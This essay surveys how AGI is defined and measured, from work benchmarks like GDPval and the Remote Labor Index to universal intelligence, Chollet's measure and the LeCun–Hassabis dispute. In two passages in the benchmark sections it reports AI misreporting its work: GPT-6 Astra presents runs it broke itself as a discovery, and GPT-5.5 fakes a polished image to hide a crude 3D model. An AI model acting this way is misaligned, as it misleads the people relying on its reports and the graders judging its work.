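No test covers the whole economy. The broadest attempt is OpenAI's own benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which draws its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP), and they cover most of the work activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. The researchers found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their finished work and had been improving at a roughly steady rate. Models did better when given more time to reason, more background on the task or a better harness.

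Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP. AI's effects are very uneven, so their benchmark concentrates on fields where advanced models could matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and omits others, such as government and real estate. This is a good way to track the progress of the strongest models, but the charter's definition is about most of the economy, so a test of it has to include the parts where AI makes little difference.

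A more serious limitation of GDPval is that its projects are self-contained. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* lists some of the work between tasks, such as going to meetings and building trust with clients over years. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it conceded that a written list of tasks leaves out part of most jobs.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on whole freelance commissions. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the index contains 240 real projects from 358 freelancers in 23 fields, worth more than $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. In one project, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable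 client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of this sixfold rise may come from a better harness, in which a second AI agent criticises the work and the first revises it. The stronger models released since July would probably score higher.

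The index also allows a rough comparison of costs. The Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, against an average fee of about $600. If every attempt cost the full $150, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result at that success rate, plus the cost of checking which results were acceptable. That is more than the average fee, even though each attempt would cost only a quarter as much.

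GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both appeared in the autumn of 2025. Models came close to experts on GDPval but failed more than 97% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. The choice of work probably explains much of this difference. The index includes a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio work, which requires an agent to operate specialist software. It isn't a representative sample of the economy, so a score of 15.8% doesn't mean that AI can do 15.8% of all paid work.

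Epoch's trial is much smaller but closer to a job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders applied Epoch's standards for its own employees, and a score of 100% meant that it would be fine to automate the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with averages of 65%. Hong and colleagues found that the models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found in the November round that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

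A company could also measure what share of the tasks its staff give to AI agents get finished without further help. If that share doubled within a year, it would be stronger evidence of progress than a better exam score, because these are real tasks that the company wanted done. But the measure would cover only the tasks that staff chose to delegate. It would understate progress if staff delegated harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned which requests tend to succeed.

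### Why exam scores run ahead of work scores

Models that do very well on exam-like benchmarks still fail most of the freelance projects. Hong and her colleagues give several reasons. Benchmark designers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones, not to compare them with people, and they favour questions that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models for the test. An exam question normally contains everything needed to answer it, whereas an employee has to find the relevant files, work out what the manager wants and notice when something has gone wrong.

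In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It didn't notice its mistake and presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. The conclusion was worthless, even though each step of the analysis might have earned marks in an exam.

Partial credit widens the gap between a system's average score and the amount of work it can finish. A score of 65% is enough to pass many exams, but Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would reject or return every piece of work in their trial that fell short of the standard. Suppose a job has ten requirements and a system has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score will be 90%, but it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Near the top of the scale, a small improvement in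 the average can produce a large increase in finished work. This is a reason to expect sudden changes in how much work AI takes over, even if its abilities improve smoothly.

Benchmark scores can also fail to predict which model will work better. Mantell and Stewart report that in October GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 ranked lower, yet the two tied in the work trial. On the Remote Labor Index, the time a person needs for a project doesn't predict whether a model will succeed at it. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

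Replacing human graders with AI makes the results look better than they are. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its grades for older models matched those given by people. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which is the kind of skill the AI workers lack. The judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could help track relative progress.

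### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft could use only OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. Under the terms VentureBeat describes, which date from when OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members, the board would decide when the company had attained AGI. These terms protected OpenAI's promise that AGI would benefit everyone, but they also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object. Fortune mentions reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

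In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a second criterion, from an undisclosed 2023 agreement. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the main passage, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter's wording, not a replacement. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

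The $100 billion figure makes sense as a business term. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The profit criterion meant that OpenAI couldn't end Microsoft's rights until its systems could earn enough to pay the early investors in full. But the figure makes little sense as a measure of intelligence, because a company can earn $100 billion by selling phones, and a company with a true AGI might earn much less if competitors had one too.

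OpenAI (2025) announced new terms on October 28 that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The declaration would also matter less, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models developed after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or which definition it would use. In February 2026 the two companies stated that the contractual definition was unchanged.

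Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The announcement doesn't mention the clause by name, but it removes the effects of AGI on payments and exclusivity.

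OpenAI and Microsoft had tried a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel of experts, then fixed dates and amounts instead. This is some evidence that the charter's wording is too vague to settle a dispute in which both sides have billions at stake, but both companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to want a simpler deal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI became free to seek deals with Microsoft's cloud rivals, such as Amazon.

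### Ability, prices and permission

The best argument for an economic definition is that the economy is already a broad test of intelligence, and nobody designed it to be easy or hard for machines. Paid work requires knowledge, reasoning and memory, as well as abilities that lists of mental abilities tend to miss, such as seeing what needs doing next. Employers and clients spend their own money, so they have good reason to notice bad work. The definition also concerns something that matters to almost everyone. A machine that could do most paid work better than people would affect wages, taxes and political power whatever its score for working memory, so a government preparing for it would care more about which jobs it could do.

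The main objection is that economic measures depend on more than ability. If the clinic's surgeons doubled their fees, the system's share of the wage bill would drop from 30% to 23%, even though its abilities had not changed. Employment figures are an even less direct measure. Companies take years to reorganise, some customers prefer to deal with a person, and the law may require a licensed professional to sign a prescription. Employment could therefore stay high long after AGI arrives, or fall because of a system that was far from general but cheap and good enough.

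Defenders can reply that the charter is about outperforming people, not replacing them, and that a trial like Epoch's measures performance without waiting for companies or legislators to act. This addresses adoption and regulation but not prices, which the words "economically valuable" make part of the definition. Relying on trials also removes some of the definition's appeal, because testers must again choose and grade sample tasks instead of just watching what happens in the economy.

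A work-based definition also doesn't require a system to be able to learn. A system that its developers had trained separately for each of a thousand jobs could meet the definition even if it couldn't learn another. Voss's ideal learner wouldn't meet it at first, before it had learned the jobs.

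## Can any system be fully general?

Definitions based on mental abilities or paid work use people as their standard. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this because they wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They took the idea common to experts' definitions of human intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and wrote it as an equation. In the equation, "wide range" means practically every environment that a computer could simulate, which makes this the most literal attempt to define full generality.

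### Adding up every environment

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program, and an environment is whatever it deals with, such as a maze or a card game. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester shouldn't assume that a machine understands instructions. Animal psychologists similarly use food because they can't explain a task to a rat.

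The agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the score and π (pi) is the agent. E is the set of all environments that a program could simulate, including those that involve chance, and μ (mu) is any one of them. Σ means "add up". V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, which cannot exceed 1.

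K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, measured as the length in bits (0s and 1s) of the shortest program that produces it. A list of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it by repeating one instruction. A list of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. A 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8, and a 4-bit one 1/16.

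Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not give a usable total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, the expected answer to an intelligence test question about the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. This weighting rewards agents that also guess the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

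The measure ranks some agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it plays only chess, one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that only records which actions have paid off after each observation scores higher, since it can make some progress almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. It considers every environment that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

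Legg and Hutter thought people might not score very high on their measure of intelligence compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a very simple environment. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a single "reference machine", an idealised computer on which they measure the length of every program. The example below has three environments and two agents, A and B.

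| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Length on machine 1 | Length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 bits | 5 bits |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32, or 0.256, and B scores 0.219. Machine 2 swaps the first two weights, so A scores 0.169 and B scores 0.281. B now ranks as the more intelligent agent, although both agents behave exactly as before.

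Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking. They pointed out that the change alters the complexity of anything by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This hardly matters for a program millions of bits long, but the score weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's complexity, so a difference of just 10 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

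Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if any reference machine is allowed, the choice of machine can change an agent's score by almost the full range of the scale. A "universal prior" is a complete set of weights for the environments. Suppose one environment gives the maximum reward for ever after one particular opening move and nothing for ever after any other, and the reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. An agent that happens to open with the right move will score close to the maximum, whatever it does afterwards. AIXI, if it was built for a different machine and opens with another move, will score close to zero. For any program, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, is "entirely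 subjective".

If agents are compared only when one does at least as well as the other everywhere, the ranking doesn't depend on the machine. In the example, a third agent, C, that scored 0.95 in all three environments would beat A and B on any machine. But Leike and Hutter showed that no two agents that behave differently can be compared this way across all computable environments, because some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the opposite.

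Their proofs use contrived machines, which they call unnatural. On ordinary machines, a simple learner would still outrank Deep Blue. But nobody has found a principled way to separate natural machines from unnatural ones. Markus Müller tried to do so by looking at how easily machines can simulate one another, but the balance he was looking for does not exist. We could require a short translation to some familiar machine, but we would then have to decide which machine counts as familiar. The equation therefore measures generality only after someone has decided which environments are simple.

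### Turning the equation into a test

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K isn't computable. It is often easy to find a program that produces a given environment, but to prove that it is the shortest, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach the true value, but nobody can calculate how close it is.

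Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians, for example, have an exact definition of a random sequence, although no set of checks can prove that a particular sequence is random. This is a fair defence of the definition, but a developer still needs a test to tell whether a new system is more general than the last one.

In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to build a universal intelligence test. They saw that sampling environments by weight would not work well, because about 16 of the simplest would carry roughly 95% of the total weight. An agent could score high by mastering trivial environments while failing at all the interesting ones. They also doubted that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at all of them.

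To make complexity computable, they defined it as the length of an environment's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a set number of turns. They used a limited sample of environments and a limited number of turns in each. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random behaviour had to earn zero on average in every environment. The most developed version of the test adjusts its difficulty to the agent and can be stopped at any time, but its score becomes more reliable the longer it runs.

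Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also required that the agent's actions could affect its rewards at every point. This excludes environments like the one in the example above, where the opening move settles everything. It also excludes ordinary draughts, unless the scoring is changed, because some positions are lost whatever the player does. This is a drawback, because life also contains irreversible mistakes, and avoiding them is presumably part of intelligence. The test also still depended on the choice of reference machine, although they expected this to matter less as the test grew longer.

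In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version to 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action, did the same exercises. Each exercise had between three and nine connected cells. Two symbols moved around the cells in a repeating pattern, one leaving rewards and the other leaving penalties, and the player had to work out which was which. The people averaged 0.237 and the algorithm 0.259, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

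The comparison favoured the algorithm, because the researchers had tuned its settings in advance on environments of the same type. Even so, they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. A defender of the equation could instead conclude that people are unimpressive in abstract environments with nothing familiar in them, as Legg and Hutter had suspected. The researchers' conclusion is more natural, but they relied on a prior idea of which environments matter when they rejected the test for failing to rank people clearly above a simple algorithm.

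### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Critics of general intelligence often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods of solving them do equally well on average.

For example, suppose a forecaster sees whether each of three days is wet or dry and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day sequences. One rule is to predict that tomorrow will be like today, and another is to predict the opposite. Each correctly predicts the fourth day in eight of the 16 sequences. No other rule can do better or worse, because any three days can be followed by either a wet day or a dry one, and a prediction is right in only one of those two sequences.

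In most real climates, wet days tend to follow wet days, so the first forecaster would win. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it applies only when all the sequences are equally likely. It shows that the first forecaster's success depends on this pattern in the weather. A learner with no assumptions about its problems can't outperform guesswork, and assumptions that help with some problems hurt with others.

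The theorem therefore rules out a system that is better than its rivals at every conceivable problem, but it has much less bearing on a world with regularities. Almost all conceivable sequences are patternless, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. An average over all of them therefore mostly reflects performance on noise, which nobody needs a machine to predict. A system could fail at nearly every conceivable problem and still handle almost everything that people, or any other inhabitants of an orderly universe, will ever face.

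Legg and Hutter similarly replied in 2007 that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, but their unequal weights depend on a reference machine, and the equation doesn't justify their choice of machine.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 this technical question became a public argument between two of the best-known people in AI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the term refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only feels general to us. His main example was chess, at which he said "we suck", because human memory is too small to search enough possible moves. The term also mattered commercially because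 AI companies had used the pursuit of AGI to attract investment and charm policymakers (Sullivan, 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*).

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory a system with the right architecture can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and today's large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines", after Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any calculation a program can specify. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the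 Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. LeCun narrowed his complaint to the vocabulary, objecting to "the use of 'general' to mean 'human level'" in a follow-up quoted in Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*. Hassabis and LeCun were closer on the state of the technology. At Davos in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Hassabis said existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun also thought language models were not a path to it.

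Hassabis is right that general and universal are different. A general practitioner treats a wide range of illnesses, and the title is still accurate even though some illnesses need a surgeon. His appeal to Turing machines is weaker. With unlimited memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, yet nobody would call it generally intelligent. General intelligence depends on whether a system can find the right program from limited experience, and being able to run every program doesn't guarantee that. His better evidence is that people learned calculus and aircraft design, although evolution did not prepare them for either.

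LeCun is right that chess reveals a human limit, since no amount of training would let a person compete with a good chess program. But a ceiling on how well people perform is compatible with their being able to learn a very wide range of things. Much of the disagreement disappears once "general" describes how many kinds of things a system can learn and "specialised" describes how far it falls short of the best possible performance at each.

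### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors developed his position in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which proposes replacing AGI as the goal of the field. A system with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) could learn to exceed people at anything important that they do, and to do useful tasks that people can't do at all. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

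They argue that a useful definition must describe something achievable, must not contradict itself and must allow people to measure progress. By these criteria they reject seven well-known definitions of AGI or intelligence. Legg and Hutter's describes something unachievable, because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues contradicts itself, because it calls a system general if it matches people, who are not general themselves. They reject the definition in OpenAI's charter because it restricts "general" to paid work, and because a tester would have to keep adding tasks indefinitely to check whether a system met it.

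Their answer to Hassabis is that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People don't notice this because they can't perceive their own blind spots. The argument is true, but it counts all possible problems equally, and most of those people can't handle are noise. Examples of useful things that people can't do are more persuasive. Bats and dolphins, for instance, navigate by echoes, and a machine limited to human abilities would lack such skills.

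Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour specialists. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do better at them. They find the same pressure in nature and in markets, where a species or company that is mediocre at everything tends to lose to specialists. The argument is sound for tasks that have nothing in common, but weaker when one skill serves many purposes, as arithmetic does in bookkeeping, carpentry and cooking. How much specialisation helps therefore depends on how much transfer there is between tasks, which has to be settled by experiment.

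An obvious objection to their paper is that it is mostly about a word. They anticipate this and answer that the wording matters when a whole field is choosing its goal, since a belief that people are fully general could lead researchers merely to imitate people. That concern about goals is reasonable, but it doesn't make the ordinary use of "general" incoherent. SAI also looks a lot like Voss's idea of AGI and Chollet's measure of intelligence, which both emphasise learning. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that LeCun himself has since identified intelligence with solving new problems without prior training.

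The new definition also depends on the word "important". A tester can measure speed of adaptation only on particular tasks, and somebody has to choose them. A hospital, an army and a film studio would choose different ones. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's charter for requiring an endless set of tests, but their own definition needs a similar set to cover everything important.

### General with respect to which tasks?

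*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how performance is scored, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar argues that until the speaker specifies all four, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined rather than false.

He sees a dilemma in defining AGI as universal problem-solving. If the problems include everything, they include some that no program can solve, such as determining for every program whether it will ever stop. If the definition leaves those out, what counts as AGI depends entirely on which problems are excluded. He considers "human-level" no better, calling it a sociological comparison because no official list of human tasks exists.

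Such a comparison can still meet his requirements if testers specify the tasks, the tools and the people, as Burnell and colleagues propose. The result then depends on those choices, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. A car's measured fuel consumption depends on the test route, and buyers can still use it to compare cars if the route resembles their own driving.

Majumdar also proves that generality can be fragile. Suppose that an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks and a system succeeds at exactly 95%. If the tasks it fails become even slightly more common, it no longer qualifies. How much this matters depends on what counts as a slight change. If a tester replaces 1% of the tasks, the success rate can fall by at most one percentage point, so a system that scored 98% would still pass. But if the tester slightly rewords every question, a system that relied on the original wording could fail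 nearly all of them. The second case is the serious one because the system would have lacked the generality that its score suggested.

Another of his results is that, with finite resources, transfer between families of tasks is limited unless they share enough structure. Learning French helps a person learn Spanish because the languages are related, but it won't help much with welding. This result is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't establish how much structure real tasks share.

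Majumdar's last result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. The reasoning resembles a classic proof about computer programs. For any program X, one can build an agent that first runs X, then behaves with great intelligence if X stops and does nothing if it never stops. A perfect certifier would have to determine whether X stops, which no procedure can do for every program. He concludes that a system can't reliably certify its own generality either, so a plan for AI to improve itself repeatedly is ill-posed if each step depends on such a certificate.

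The proof applies to a certifier that must never be wrong about any possible agent. Testers need much less, so they can set a deadline, fail any agent that doesn't answer in time, and try a fixed list of tasks one by one. For a larger collection, a random sample of 1,000 tasks will usually estimate the success rate to within about three percentage points. A self-improving system could test each new version the same way, without proving that it was an AGI.

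## Must AGI cope with what it was never trained on?

A random sample of tasks shows how often a system succeeds within the collection the tasks came from, but not how it would handle a task from outside. Many researchers think the outside task is what matters, and that an AGI must be able to reason about things absent from its training and learn to do things nobody trained it to do. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Raphaël Millière told Scienceline (2026) that the question about current models is "how much do they generalize, beyond memorization?"

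This requirement exists because developers can make a system skilled at particular tasks by training it on enough examples. Suppose a bank collects every question its customers asked in the past ten years, pays experts to write answers and trains a system on all of them. The system will do very well until the bank launches a new kind of account, which the training data doesn't cover. ARC Prize argues that skill gained through unlimited training data or built-in knowledge hides how well the system itself can generalise.

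### Chollet's degrees of generalisation

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, turned this argument into a theory in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those already encountered, and distinguishes three main degrees of it.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A spam filter sorting emails it has not seen before |
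| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide family of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A person learning to fly a plane or write software |

In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems had not reached broad generalisation, and that the only examples of extreme generalisation were people and possibly some other animals. His definition requires success only across the range of things people can learn, not at every computable task, so it avoids most of the objections to universal intelligence.

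Chollet also distinguished what is new to a system from what is new to its developer. A household robot may never have encountered a gas hob, but if its developer foresaw gas hobs and wrote a routine for them, the developer did the thinking. He therefore gives full credit only when the situation is new to both the system and its developer. This rule is easy to apply to a hand-written program but much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has read all of the model's training text and its developers can't list what they prepared it for.

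### Skill divided by what it cost

Chollet's formula, without some of its weights, is:

Intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it gets from training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the training material reveals. Chollet measures all three as fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task to a chosen standard. Priors of 0.1, for example, mean the system starts with a tenth of what it needs. The full formula also gives more weight to more valuable tasks and accounts for the different courses of training that would bring the system up to the standard.

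Suppose two programs learn the same unfamiliar card game and end up equally good at it.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games | 20 | 2,000,000 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Score | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 |

A tournament between them would end in a draw, but A's score is six times as high. B took in more information, and its two million games covered almost every situation that matters, leaving it little to work out for itself. Built-in knowledge lowers the score too. If A's developer had written most of a winning strategy into it, so that its priors were 0.9 and practice added only 0.1, A would score 0.6.

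Nobody can calculate these fractions for a real task, because the formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on shortest programs, so testers need a substitute. ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measures efficiency by the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. Reasoning between moves doesn't count, so a machine that uses enormous computing power before each move could still match a person who plays quickly.

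A deeper objection is that learning fast is only part of what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning shows intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. A patient would rather have an excellent surgeon who took twenty years to train than a beginner who learns twice as fast. Goldfeder and colleagues, who favour learning as the goal, distinguish definitions of AGI that require a system to do tasks from those that require it to learn them.

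### The case that language models are already general

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make the best-known opposing argument in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They agree with Chollet that general systems, unlike narrow ones, can handle tasks they weren't trained on, but they think language models could already do this.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that a system trained to do fifty things is still narrow, because engineers picked all fifty in advance. A language model, however, can attempt anything a user can describe. It can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, or from a description alone. In one of their examples, the model must produce "equiantonyms", which the prompt defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. Models can also translate between two languages without having seen any translations between them. The two authors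 call learning from the prompt especially meaningful, because it extends a model's range beyond the tasks in its training text.

Agüera y Arcas offered Musser an explanation for how a system trained only to predict the next word can do so much else. He called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it leads to much broader abilities, because predicting text requires knowledge of the world. People can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, so language doesn't play this role in them. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

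He and Norvig admit that the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. They compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. The comparison supports their claim that a system can be general before it works well. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, places their essay in a long line of premature announcements. He recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. This record is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that their idea of generality is wrong.

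A more direct challenge is that the tasks may not have been very new. "Equiantonyms" was an invented word, but opposites and letter counts are both familiar from ordinary text. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that basic language models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. It says newer reasoning models have some real ability to adapt, but can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can check their answers exactly. ARC Prize says human reasoning, by contrast, is not tied to knowledge of a field.

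People, too, depend on familiar material to learn quickly. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple platform game, then changed how ladders, enemies and solid ground looked while keeping the underlying game the same. With the main visual clues hidden, the average time to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty, and players explored almost at random, although they did eventually finish.

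### What is left that a model has not seen?

Even training data that includes much of what people have ever written leaves out a great deal that a task could be about. A model can't have read about events that happened after its training ended, or what a patient told a doctor this morning. Some knowledge has never been written down, such as the noise one particular pump makes before it fails. Tasks can also involve newly invented games or things that nobody has discovered yet.

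These gaps require different abilities. To use a private fact, such as a patient's allergy, a model usually needs only to find it in the prompt, because its training already covered allergies. To play an invented game, it may have to work out the rules from experience. To discover a theorem, it must derive a new result from rules that mathematicians have known for centuries.

Recombining known ideas can produce something new, although critics sometimes dismiss what models produce as mere recombination. Millière mentions asking an image generator for a pelican riding a bicycle, which puts two familiar things together in an unfamiliar way. If recombination never counted, most human inventions wouldn't count either. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, oil-based ink and a screw press like those used for wine. A mathematical proof can consist entirely of familiar steps and still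 establish something nobody knew. *ARC-AGI-3* itself cites an example, published by the physicist Steve Hsu in late 2025, of an AI system finding a new result in quantum physics.

A more reasonable requirement would concern how the system arrived at the combination. Drawing the pelican is easier than thinking of it, because the user has already chosen the parts. A system shows more generality if it discovers on its own that an idea from one field solves a problem in another, or notices that its existing concepts don't fit and forms a better one.

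### How much reading is allowed?

Some researchers object to how much data AI systems are trained on, regardless of its content. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. He said it would be more compact than a person and would have "read far less than us", yet would learn and reason much better. This standard is stricter than ARC Prize's definition, which requires only that a system learn as efficiently as people do.

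Current models are far from meeting either standard. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), which is between 50,000 and about a million times as much. In *More learning, less data*, the AI researcher Albert Gu infers that a more efficient way of learning must exist, since people use one.

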